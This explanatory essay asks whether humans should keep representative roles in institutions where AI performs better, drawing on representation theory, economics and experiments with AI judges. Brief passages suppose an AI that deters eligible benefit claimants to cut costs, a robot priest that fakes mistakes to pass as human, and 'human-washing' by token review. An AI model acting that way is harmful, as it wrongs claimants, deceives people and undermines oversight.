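# Whether humans should keep representative roles in institutions where machines outperform them

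## What a representative role is and what machines may do better

A representative role is a position whose holder speaks or decides on behalf of other people, such as legislator, juror, worker director or citizens' panel member. Humans have always filled these positions because nothing else could. If AI systems come to do the work of agencies, courts, firms and legislatures better than people do, societies will have to decide whether to keep humans in some of these positions anyway. A reservation is a rule that only a human may hold a given role, however well a machine could do it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which roles, if any, should be reserved, and why.

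In a hypothetical public agency that pays disability and unemployment benefits, AI decides all 100,000 claims a year. It reads each application, checks earnings and medical evidence, pays or refuses, and writes a letter explaining the result. It makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who used to do the job, and it answers in minutes instead of weeks. The agency also has three bodies with seats to fill. An appeals panel hears people who think the agency got their claim wrong. A board sets the agency's priorities and the rules that the AI applies. A claimants' panel tells the board what the system is like for claimants. Which of these seats, if any, must people hold?

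### What it means to represent someone

Most discussions of representation still start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Pitkin separated several things that people mean by the word. One is authorisation: the chair of the agency's board represents the public in this sense because an elected minister appointed her under a statute. Another is accountability, which exists if a parliamentary committee can make her explain a run of wrongful refusals, or if voters can throw out the minister who chose her. Descriptive representation is a matter of resemblance, as when four in ten claimants have a chronic illness and so do four in ten members of the claimants' panel. Substantive representation means acting for people, in their interest. A board member who has never claimed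 a benefit in his life, but who gets an unfair deadline changed, represents claimants in that way. (Pitkin also had a symbolic sense, in which a representative stands for people roughly as a monarch does, and succeeds so far as they accept her.)

Authorisation concerns whether a representative holds her post rightfully, and accountability concerns whether anyone can remove her or make her answer. Neither provides a test of how well she behaves, but the other two senses of representation do. The test of resemblance is accuracy, and the test of acting for someone is results. Pitkin thought that people often disagree about what representatives should do because they have different senses in mind.

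A machine may be a representative in some of these senses but not others. Parliament could authorise an AI system to sit on the appeals panel by passing a law, and the system might well serve claimants' interests better than a tired lawyer would. It is much less clear how it could resemble claimants, since it has never been ill or out of work. Accountability is the hardest sense to meet, because punishment presumably means little to a system with no career to lose. But the political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued that theorists rely too heavily on punishment even for humans, since it often fails, and that the represented do better to select someone who already wants what they want and then have her explain her decisions. Designers can try to select an AI system's aims in a similar way, and the system can certainly produce explanations. It is disputed whether an explanation is enough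 when nobody can punish the one who gives it.

### Cases, rules and reports

What the holder of a role does matters as much as the title. Jurors and members of the agency's appeals panel decide individual cases under rules that somebody else made. Legislators, worker directors and the agency's board set goals and rules, so they decide what counts as a good result and who loses by it. Members of a citizens' panel or the claimants' panel tell those with the power to act what people want. Many roles combine these jobs. A legislator, for example, votes on rules and also tells ministers what her district thinks.

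Machine performance is easier to check in some of the three jobs than in others. A decision in a single case can often be checked against a fact, such as whether the claimant's income was below the limit. A report of people's wishes can be checked, at least partly, by asking them. Setting rules has no right answer to check against, and it also raises an old dispute about how closely a representative should follow the people she represents. A delegate carries out their expressed wishes, while a trustee follows her own view of what is best. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin wanted to keep both demands, so that a representative serves people's interests in a way that stays responsive to their wishes.

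Governments have begun to let machines decide individual cases. On 29 May 2026 New Zealand's Parliament passed a welfare law that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry describes a narrower use in *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes*, which limits automation to simple rules-based decisions that need no staff discretion and excludes generative AI (the technology behind ChatGPT). It estimates that the change will save about NZ$84 million a year in operating expenses from 2028/29. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that a person will always review a decision if the claimant challenges it. The minister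 stressed in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the rules on who qualifies have not changed.

In New Zealand, then, software may decide ordinary benefit cases, a human hears challenges to those decisions, and elected politicians keep control of the rules. This means that a government will accept benefit decisions with no substantial human involvement, though not every government does. Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia, states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims. New Zealand's software follows fixed criteria, so its use is not evidence that AI judges better than a caseworker.

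The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan, announced in April 2026, to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within two years. This target may be soft. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at Reem Finance, who thought 50% was achievable if the count includes services where AI only assists. He thought trust and accountability were still holding back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

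### Whose goals the machine serves

When one party asks another to pursue her goals, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. The benefits agency contains a chain of such pairs. The public is the principal of the minister and the board, and the board is the principal of the AI. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, applied this vocabulary to AI systems. In their account, delegation is useful because the agent has more ability, knowledge or time than the principal, but only if the principal leaves the agent some discretion. That discretion is also what causes harm when the two want different things. Delegation can fail at three steps, because the principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and have the agent turn it into the right actions. The second step fails, for example, when a board wants fair and speedy decisions but asks only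 for speedy ones.

Korinek and Balwit then ask who the principal is. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, a social network's recommendation system captures users' attention, as its operator wants, but also polarises their politics. The operator learns of this and changes nothing. A similar problem could arise at the benefits agency. Suppose a minister wants to cut the benefits bill by five per cent, and the AI finds that one more request for documents makes many eligible people give up. Adding that request would give the minister the saving at the expense of people the agency exists to help.

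How a system's failure is classified can depend entirely on what its operator wanted. Korinek and Balwit count biased hiring software as a failure of direct alignment because the operator in their example had set out to avoid bias. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a set of conference slides, classifies a biased screening algorithm as a direct success and a social failure because its operator wanted only efficient screening. His remedy for direct failures is better engineering, while social failures call for better institutions, and representative roles are one option.

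Society often has no ready-made set of goals to give a machine. Suppose three board members are deciding whether to spend some spare money on higher payments, wider eligibility or faster decisions. Ann ranks the options in that order. Ben prefers wider eligibility, then faster decisions, then higher payments. Cara prefers faster decisions, then higher payments, then wider eligibility. Two of the three (Ann and Cara) put higher payments above wider eligibility, two (Ann and Ben) put wider eligibility above faster decisions, and two (Ben and Cara) put faster decisions above higher payments. The majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility that Condorcet noticed in 1785. Even an AI system that knew all three rankings perfectly would have no majority ranking to carry out. Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into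 a consistent social ranking meets a short list of mild conditions unless it lets a single person dictate the result.

Korinek and Balwit propose the more modest goal of having AI systems respect the choices on which nearly everyone agrees, such as saving lives, and leaving the rest to governance. They expect people to agree on less as the group grows. They also argue that an operator's good intentions are not enough, because if he is wrong about what society wants, or society changes its mind, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". They see this as a serious risk wherever no democratic process exists to correct him.

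### What better performance leaves open

A machine outperforms a person in a role if it does the tasks of that role more accurately, faster or more cheaply, judged by a goal already fixed. Even the "perfect AI" that Yao (2026) grants for the sake of argument in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* executes every task without error only once somebody has specified the goals, constraints and roles. Who may specify them remains open. In New Zealand's new process, for example, the ministry will contact caregivers 25 working days before a child's eighteenth birthday to ask whether the child is still financially dependent and in education. If it receives no information, the child automatically drops out of the caregiver's payments. Software could apply that rule a million times without error, but its accuracy would not settle whether silence should count as a "no" when the family may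 have moved house or be in crisis.

Yao stipulates that the perfect AI has no authority over purposes, so the thought experiment cannot prove that machines should never have it. Whether a sufficiently capable system would also choose goals better depends on the standard for judging goals, and that standard is what is in dispute. People who believe that human welfare is objective and that experts can measure it will find this less troubling than people who believe that a community's goals are whatever its members decide by a fair procedure, and performance data will not settle their disagreement.

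Korinek's slides arrange AI systems by how much of this the human keeps. A tool computes, an adviser recommends, a delegated agent decides how to pursue objectives that a human sets, and an autonomous actor also interprets or sets the objectives. He sees the economy moving rapidly from advisers to delegated agents, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its own laboratory in similar terms. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that, by its own measurements, the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share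 of what the agents write.

The agents also still need human help to carry out tasks. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. People may therefore still set the priorities as much because of the systems' current limits as because of any view about who ought to choose. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028.

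### Why comparative advantage does not settle it

Economists have a well-known reason to expect that people will keep some work even if machines become better at everything. Suppose that in an hour one AI system can decide 100 claims or conduct 10 interviews with claimants, while a caseworker can decide 2 claims or conduct 2 interviews, and that the agency needs 2 interviews an hour. If the machine does the interviews, it spends 12 minutes on them and decides 80 claims in the remaining 48. The caseworker decides 2 more, which makes 82. If the caseworker does the interviews instead, the machine decides 100. In the time each takes to do one interview, the machine could decide 10 claims and the caseworker only 1, so the caseworker has the comparative advantage in interviewing, and the agency would get less done if it left her idle.

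The principle implies that some task will be worth giving her, but not that she can live on the pay. Two interviews take 12 minutes of machine time. If the agency can rent more machine time at $10 an hour, it can buy those interviews for $2, so on cost alone it will not pay a person more than $2 for her hour. If the price of machine time drops to $1 an hour, her ceiling is 20 cents. At $200 an hour, it would be $40. Her pay therefore depends largely on how scarce computing power stays and on whether claimants will pay extra, as customers or taxpayers, for a human voice. Economists' models of the long run differ on this.

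Comparative advantage also doesn't determine who has authority. The caseworker got the interviews because of the productivity figures in the example, and with different figures she would be sorting the post. An interviewer gathers facts but doesn't make decisions. People get seats on the board or the appeals panel through a statute, an appointment or a vote.

So whether humans should keep these roles has to be argued directly, and there are five main views. Some people would give each role to whichever human or machine performs it best, and would count the errors, delay and expense that any other choice causes the agency. Others would leave the matter to public demand, expecting citizens who want a person to hear their appeal to insist on one. A third group would reserve certain roles for humans on principle, because they think an institution owes people a human decision-maker even where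 a machine would decide better. A fourth would reserve roles to protect human influence, fearing that people will gradually lose it in institutions that no longer need them to run. A fifth would let AI delegates act as representatives, each speaking, bargaining or voting for one particular person.

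## The case for giving each role to the best performer

People who would give each role to its best performer start with those harmed when a human office-holder makes a mistake that a machine would have avoided. In the benefits agency, a caseworker might misread a consultant's letter and refuse the claim of a woman with multiple sclerosis. If he was there only because a rule reserved his job for a human, she loses out because of other people's attachment to human decision-makers. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, apply this argument to courts. They expect that well-calibrated artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, with less noise and discrimination, and that insisting on a worse human service "may seem brutish".

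The argument doesn't always need the machine to be more accurate. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, describes waiting months to contest a traffic ticket and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He thinks courts should explore such rulings in minor cases if they are about as fair as a human judge's but faster and cheaper, with the parties' consent and perhaps a right of appeal to a human. But accuracy makes the argument much stronger. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, thinks much of the public may be unable to accept robot judges that are materially less accurate than human ones, but that the case looks different if they prove more accurate.

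### What reservation costs at the agency

Invented figures can illustrate how large the cost could be. Suppose caseworkers would get 8% of the agency's 100,000 yearly claims wrong and the AI would get 3% wrong. Suppose also that a wrong decision does €2,000 of harm on average, and that a decision costs €100 if a person makes it and €1 if the AI does.

| | People decide | AI decides | Added by reservation |
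|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 8,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm from wrong decisions | €16m | €6m | €10m |
| Expense of deciding | €10m | €0.1m | €9.9m |
| Total | €26m | €6.1m | €19.9m |

Reserving every decision for a human would cost €19.9 million a year, or €199 a claim, and would give 5,000 more people the wrong answer.

Claimants bear most of the €10 million in added harm. If the agency has a fixed budget, they also bear the €9.9 million, because it comes out of benefits. Otherwise taxpayers bear it, and adding the two sums is risky. For example, if the AI got 12% of claims wrong, harm would rise to €24 million, but the total would be €24.1 million, still below the €26 million that human decisions cost. To save taxpayers money, the agency would then be wronging 4,000 more claimants a year than humans would. So the argument from victims supports the machine only if its mistakes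 are fewer or less harmful.

If a board of eleven people set the agency's rules, and each seat cost €100,000 a year, the board would cost €1.1 million. That is €11 a claim, or about one eighteenth of the cost of reserving case decisions for people. Reserving appeals for people would also be cheap, because few claimants appeal. If 2,000 did, and people were as fallible on appeals as on first decisions, the cost would be about €0.4 million. On these figures, efficiency is a strong argument against reserving case decisions but a weak one against reserving a few seats that set goals.

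A bad rule does more damage than a bad decision because it applies to everyone, so the panel could do a lot of harm. It would do as much harm as reserving every decision for humans if its rules harmed about 9,400 more claimants a year than a machine's rules would. But to count those claimants, someone has to decide what counts as harm and whether a late payment to one family is worse than a refusal to another, and those decisions are much of the panel's work.

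The reply is stronger where nearly everyone shares the standard. Nobody wants a rule that sends deadline letters to addresses the agency knows are out of date. If the AI can predict that a proposed rule will do this, a panel that adopts it anyway has made a mistake, and the people harmed have the same complaint as the woman with multiple sclerosis. But the panel can ask the AI for such predictions before it votes, so people can keep the vote and still use what the AI predicts.

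### When human work stops paying for itself

Korinek and Juelfs extend the efficiency argument from single jobs to the whole economy. They write output as F(ℓ, m), the amount that ℓ units of labour and m units of machines produce together. Labour is perfectly substitutable if, for any amount of labour, there is some quantity of extra machines, Δm, such that

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

Under this condition, a firm or agency could dismiss everyone, add enough machines, and produce at least as much as before. The condition can hold even if the machines cost a thousand times as much as the people.

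Strong economic redundancy adds a condition on cost. Korinek and Juelfs set the cost of using one unit of machines to 1 and write c₀ for the cost of keeping one unit of labour alive. Labour is strongly redundant if any group of workers ℓ can be replaced by extra machines Δm such that Δm < c₀ℓ, which means that replacing the workers costs less than feeding and housing them. For example, if a caseworker needs €15,000 a year to survive and a machine that does her whole job costs €2,000, no employer who looks only at cost will pay her enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs point out that falling prices could make even very expensive automation affordable within a working lifetime. If the cost of machines halves every two years, a job that costs $1 billion to automate today will cost $1,000 to automate in about 40 years.

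People could lose their livelihoods even if machines never learned to do everything. Labour is weakly redundant if the output added by one more unit of it, F_ℓ(ℓ, m), is less than the cost of keeping a worker alive, c₀. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of an economy that needs a worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Human labour is still essential, but one person supplies all that is needed, and wages for everyone else fall below subsistence. Reserving roles for humans by law could create a similar situation. If every public agency had to have eleven humans on its board, the agencies couldn't run without people, but most people would be no better paid.

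Korinek and Juelfs then ask how much each person should work. They imagine a utilitarian planner who divides up work and income so as to make total welfare as large as possible. This planner gives everyone the same income, since an extra euro does less good for someone who already has more. She doesn't give everyone the same work. An hour's work costs each person an hour of leisure, which the model values equally for all, but some people produce much more in the hour than others. A person should work only if

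w × F_ℓ × u′ > v′(1),

where w is the person's productivity, F_ℓ is again what a unit of labour adds to output, u′ is the value of a little more consumption, and v′(1) is the value of the first hour of leisure given up.

For example, suppose the planner values that hour of leisure at €10. She will tell someone who produces €6 an hour to stay at home, and someone who produces €30 an hour to work. If machines then make everyone much richer, extra goods matter less, and the hour of leisure might become worth €35 of goods. She will now tell both to stay at home. The least productive stop working first, and if machines alone produce enough, everybody stops. Korinek and Juelfs describe the less productive as having a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure. Most welfare systems do the reverse when they press people with low earning power to take jobs.

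Korinek and Juelfs also model the company, structure and sense of purpose that work can provide. In this version, people who enjoy their jobs stop working later than equally productive people who dislike theirs. If someone enjoys her first hour of work more than the leisure it replaces, the planner never phases her out, even if she produces nothing. Work may also benefit other people, for instance by keeping society politically stable. Korinek and Juelfs accept that this could justify a policy of encouraging work, but they conjecture that in the long run there would be better ways of getting the same benefits.

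By this test, a bored and error-prone judge should leave the job early, while a member of the claimants' panel who loves the work could stay for life. But someone else has given the planner her goal of adding up everyone's welfare with equal weights. Korinek and Juelfs also consider unequal weights, under which people with greater weight work less and consume more. They cite Meyer and Sullivan's (2017) estimate that Americans at the 90th percentile consume about four times as much as those at the 10th. Under a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, they calculate that a planner would choose that distribution only if she valued the richer group's welfare 16 times as much. The right work and income for everyone therefore depend heavily on the weights, and the phase-out result does not establish who should choose them, though legislators spend much of their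 time fighting over something like them.

### What a person's work is worth after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes a somewhat better future for human labour. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He divides this work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people can still help with it. Some supplementary work stays entirely human because computing power has better uses.

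Workers then earn at most the value of the computing power they save, just as the caseworker's pay for interviews could not exceed the price of the machine time those interviews freed. In Restrepo's model, this limit applies to everyone's wages. It stays fixed while output grows with the stock of computers, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion human brains, at a generous 10¹⁸ operations a second each, would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of that.

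Yet in Restrepo's model total wages never fall below their level before AGI, whereas Korinek and Juelfs fear that wages could fall below subsistence. The difference arises largely from their assumptions about land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If only labour and computing power are scarce, they can always do this, so in a competitive market workers as a whole must earn at least as much outside the zone. If energy is scarce too, workers in the zone have to bid for it against the owners of machines that use it better, and wages are no longer guaranteed to stay at their earlier level. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think the gains to workers are much less certain. They add that the owners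 of AI systems might use their wealth to gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then receive less than the value of what they produce.

Restrepo classifies work by whether economic growth needs it. He treats decision making as an input to production, like logistics, and doesn't ask whose wishes the decisions should follow. He lists it as a possible bottleneck and judicial work as possibly supplementary. Taken at face value, this would leave judges human and hand the running of institutions to machines, which is nearly the opposite of what the agency's figures support. Human judges wouldn't keep their present standing either. At the agency's prices, his model would have people decide claims only if they would do it for €1 apiece or less, even if they were as accurate as the AI.

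A human judge or board member on a proper salary would therefore need some justification besides output. One possible justification is that people value the service partly because a human provides it. Thompson and colleagues think this is obviously true of sport, where no amount of computing power could replace an athlete's struggle. Restrepo anticipates this argument with a medical example, asking whether anyone would keep sick children from a superb AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". A claimant who mainly wants the right answer about her benefits seems closer to the sick child than to the sports fan, though this assumes that there is a right answer and that the machine is better at finding it.

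### Whether AI judges better or only more strictly

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in a war crimes prosecution before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. If judges only apply the law, precedent should affect their decisions and sympathy for the defendant should not.

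Sympathy influenced the federal judges, and precedent had much less effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent strongly and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges. According to their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

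Posner described a second experiment in a lecture on 16 April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. It concerned choice of law, which determines whose rules govern a dispute that involves more than one jurisdiction. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

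These are short written cases, and a judge who sees a real defendant may act differently. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Still, the evidence suggests that AI can already beat judges at applying a clear rule to settled facts, which is most of what the agency needs from its caseworkers.

It is harder to say whether this makes AI a better judge. Posner thinks not. He pointed out that law students show the same rigid formalism, and asked his audience whether they would want students to be judges. The experienced judges may have departed from precedent because they sensed when a rule would do an injustice. Claude, which drafted the summary for Posner and Saran's post, wrote that AI judges could be valuable where rules should be applied strictly and emotion might cloud judgment. Posner and Saran added a comment that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases".

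The outcome of this dispute could reverse the agency's comparison of the caseworkers and the AI. Suppose a rule says that claimants who miss an appointment lose their benefit, and a claimant misses hers because she is in a coma. If a caseworker pays her anyway, an auditor who checks decisions against the rules will count the payment as an error. Now suppose that half of the caseworkers' 8% were departures of this kind, and that the AI followed the rule in all of those cases. The caseworkers would then be wronging 4,000 claimants a year and the AI 7,000, which is the original 3,000 plus the 4,000 it wronged by following the rule. The AI would still be much cheaper, but the argument from victims would now favour the caseworkers.

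Half is probably far too high for a benefits agency, where most claims depend on facts such as income and age. Sympathy is also an unreliable guide to injustice. A judge who goes easier on a defendant for coming across well is harsher on one who did the same thing but makes a worse impression. A claimant who is rude or writes poor English may be safer with a machine whose decision doesn't depend on manners or writing. Defenders of the machine can add that if the agency wants exceptions for people in comas, its board should write them into the rules so that everyone in that situation gets them. This is a good answer for exceptions the board can foresee. For the rest, the AI would have to set rules aside when appropriate, and Posner and Saran could not get GPT-4o to do this by instructing it.

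More capable models may not settle the matter, because different models already give different answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and compensation would leave the other party no worse off. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Many economists would agree with GPT-5, but many people who think that promises matter would prefer Claude's advice. An agency that chooses between two such systems is partly choosing its rules, so its board should make that choice, even if the board then leaves every case to the machine.

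Posner gave other reasons for keeping human judges. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and it learns law from published opinions, which often leave out what influenced the judge. Courts also respond to one another and to political pressure in ways that would be hard to reproduce. When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This last reason is process-based, and making models more accurate would not address it.

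### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Political philosophers presented a version of this argument before AI made it practical. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He asks us to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant could justly complain, because the jury has power over his life and he is entitled to have that power used competently. Brennan thinks citizens can make the same complaint about an ignorant electorate, whose choices bind people who voted the other way. His remedies include giving better-informed citizens extra votes, or limiting the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

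Brennan's principle doesn't quite support replacing human office-holders with better-informed machines. He objects to incompetent rulers, and a board can be competent without being the best available. A patient can complain about a surgeon who operates drunk, but it's less clear that she can complain about a good surgeon because a slightly better one works across town. The case for removing a competent human board needs the stronger premise that people are entitled to the best available decision-maker.

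David Estlund had already argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that expertise does not confer authority. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to command anyone. "You might be correct," he replies to the expert, "but what makes you boss?" For Estlund, political power must have a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Any test of wisdom might also favour a group with shared biases that nobody has noticed. Brennan answers that he is only denying that incompetent people have a right to rule others, not making experts the boss.

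Estlund thinks that results matter. If they didn't, he says, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since it treats everyone equally. In his view, democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, in a way that all reasonable people can accept. So a human board that did no better than chance could not defend itself by pointing to the procedure that chose it.

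Estlund's objection hardly applies to the AI that decides claims. A statute gives it power over claimants, as one did for the caseworkers before it, and its accuracy is only the reason Parliament might choose it. The objection does apply to the argument that an AI should take over the board simply because it knows more about what would be good for claimants. A claimant who thinks the agency should spend its money on faster decisions, when the AI ranks higher payments first, can reasonably ask why that ranking should bind her. The objection doesn't rule out a vote by Parliament to give the AI a seat, because the AI's authority would then come from the vote instead of its expertise.

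## Whether public demand would keep people in these roles

Parliament is unlikely to give an AI a seat on the agency's board if most voters hate the idea. Some people think this means there is no need to reserve roles for humans, because citizens will keep wanting human priests, judges and lawmakers, and institutions will keep supplying them. Korinek and Juelfs consider this objection to their forecast that human labour may stop paying for itself. They call jobs "nostalgic" if people would still hire humans for them just because they are human, even if machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

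Leaving the matter to demand has a practical advantage over passing a law today, because lawmakers might guess wrong about what people will value later. The agency can stop paying people to read forms if claimants turn out not to care who reads them, and it can keep a human panel for appeals if claimants insist on meeting a person.

### Reasons for preferring a person

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three kinds of reason why people might prefer a human to do a task even after machines do it better: aesthetic, achievement and empathy. For aesthetic reasons, visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it, and customers pay extra for a hand-tailored suit. Such reasons probably create little demand for human representatives, because although a fine speech in Parliament may be a work of art, people don't value a letter about housing costs for its beauty.

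Susskind's example of achievement is chess. A computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and software is now far stronger than any human, but the game has become more popular because spectators enjoy seeing a person do well by human standards. A claimant, however, has no reason to judge the panel hearing her appeal by human standards. A panel that gets 92% of cases right may be doing impressively for humans, but it still decides the other 8% wrongly. Elections are partly a sporting contest, so people might still want to watch human candidates compete, but that is a weak reason to let the winner govern.

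Empathy is more relevant to the agency. Susskind distinguishes understanding what another person feels from feeling it oneself. Machines are getting good at the first, but he sees no progress on the second and expects none unless someone builds a conscious AI. A man whose payments stopped while his wife was dying may want the appeals panel to include someone who has lost a relative. The same wish could be a reason to keep humans on the claimants' panel. It applies less to the board, which sets rules for 100,000 claims and meets hardly any of the claimants.

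Susskind also warns that people often confuse what they want with the usual way of getting it. Many shoppers who liked a friendly cashier now use the automated checkout. If the widower mainly wants his payments back, a sympathetic listener was only the agency's way of finding out what had happened to him, and a machine may be able to find that out differently.

People may also believe that a human *ought* to judge them, whatever they would prefer. Susskind treats this moral belief separately from preferences, though he admits that the two can be hard to tell apart. Answers to an opinion poll about whether people would accept a robot judge usually reflect both.

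### What nostalgic jobs depend on

Korinek and Juelfs think nostalgic jobs will survive only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay for the human. They doubt that people will even be able to tell the difference. A robot priest, for example, might understand the human psyche better than any human priest and might make a few deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

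Public institutions have some ways to show that a human holds a role. A legislator campaigns in person, and a statute can require an agency to name the members of its appeals panel. But a claimant who wants a human's judgement can know that a panel member is human and still not know whether she studied the file or signed whatever the AI had drafted.

On the second assumption, Susskind argues that almost everyone who prefers a human would accept a machine if its results were enough better. Suppose a claimant would pay €50 to have a person decide her case, and a wrong decision would do her €2,000 of harm. If people get 8% of cases wrong and the AI gets 7% wrong, the AI's greater accuracy is worth €20 to her, so she prefers the person. If the AI's error rate then falls to 3%, its greater accuracy is worth €100 and she prefers the machine, although she values having a person decide as much as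 before.

People's tastes could also change. Susskind imagines listeners who come to value a piece of music because an AI wrote it, drawing on more human experience than any composer could have. Claimants might come to resent having their medical records read by a tired stranger, or they might value a human hearing more as it became rarer. Nobody has good evidence about tastes that far ahead, which is a problem for anyone whose argument relies on them.

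Whether people can afford a human decision-maker depends largely on who pays. In the agency's figures, a decision costs €99 more if a person makes it. A claimant with no earnings may be unable to pay that, however much she wants a human to hear her appeal. If the agency pays, the total cost is small because few claimants appeal. Korinek and Juelfs ask the larger question of whether nostalgic jobs could employ enough people to support wages across the economy. Even if demand is too low for that, it could still keep Parliament human, since a country needs only a few hundred legislators.

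### What people think of machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments that serve as the earlier benchmark on acceptance. Americans read about John, who lost a legal decision. In the first experiment he was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

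| Average change in fairness rating | September 2020 (1,710 people) | March 2021 (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the human judge as fairer, but the larger of the two gaps was less than a tenth of the scale's range. The gap was no wider when a ten-year difference in prison time was at stake than when a $2,500 camera was. A hearing before an algorithm raised ratings about as much as a hearing before a person. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned in a way people could follow was rated about as fair as a human judge who did neither. This is useful to an agency that can't afford human hearings for everyone, though a human judge who did both was still rated fairer.

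The researchers then estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27.3%. Views on whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and views on whether John felt he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2.0%. These estimates rest on statistical assumptions that Chen and colleagues say nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, empathy explains less of the preference for human judges than one might expect, and that preference could shrink if algorithms built a better record.

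Participants had read that the decision-maker was very accurate, whether human or machine, and they still had more doubts about the machine, so publishing good accuracy figures may not persuade people. There are two reasons to be cautious about these results, though. The experiments never described a machine that was *more* accurate than the human judge, which is the case Korinek and Juelfs's second assumption covers. Participants were also rating a stranger's case, and someone who has just lost her own benefits may see it differently.

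The newest experiments add an option missing from the early ones, in which a human consults an algorithm and keeps the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to a seminar notice of the same name from the Dutch law journal NJB, the experiments also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Adding a human eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges' decisions as significantly less fair than human ones, but rated joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human ones.

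This suggests that the public could accept AI in courts, but it weakens the view that demand will protect human judgement. If people are as content with a judge who glances at the algorithm's answer as with one who works through the case, an agency can satisfy them by keeping a human judge who has no real work to do. Chen and colleagues call this danger human-washing, because nominal oversight could make a badly flawed process look legitimate. The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so an agency that looked only at average ratings would miss the latter group's remaining doubts.

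### Officials and politicians

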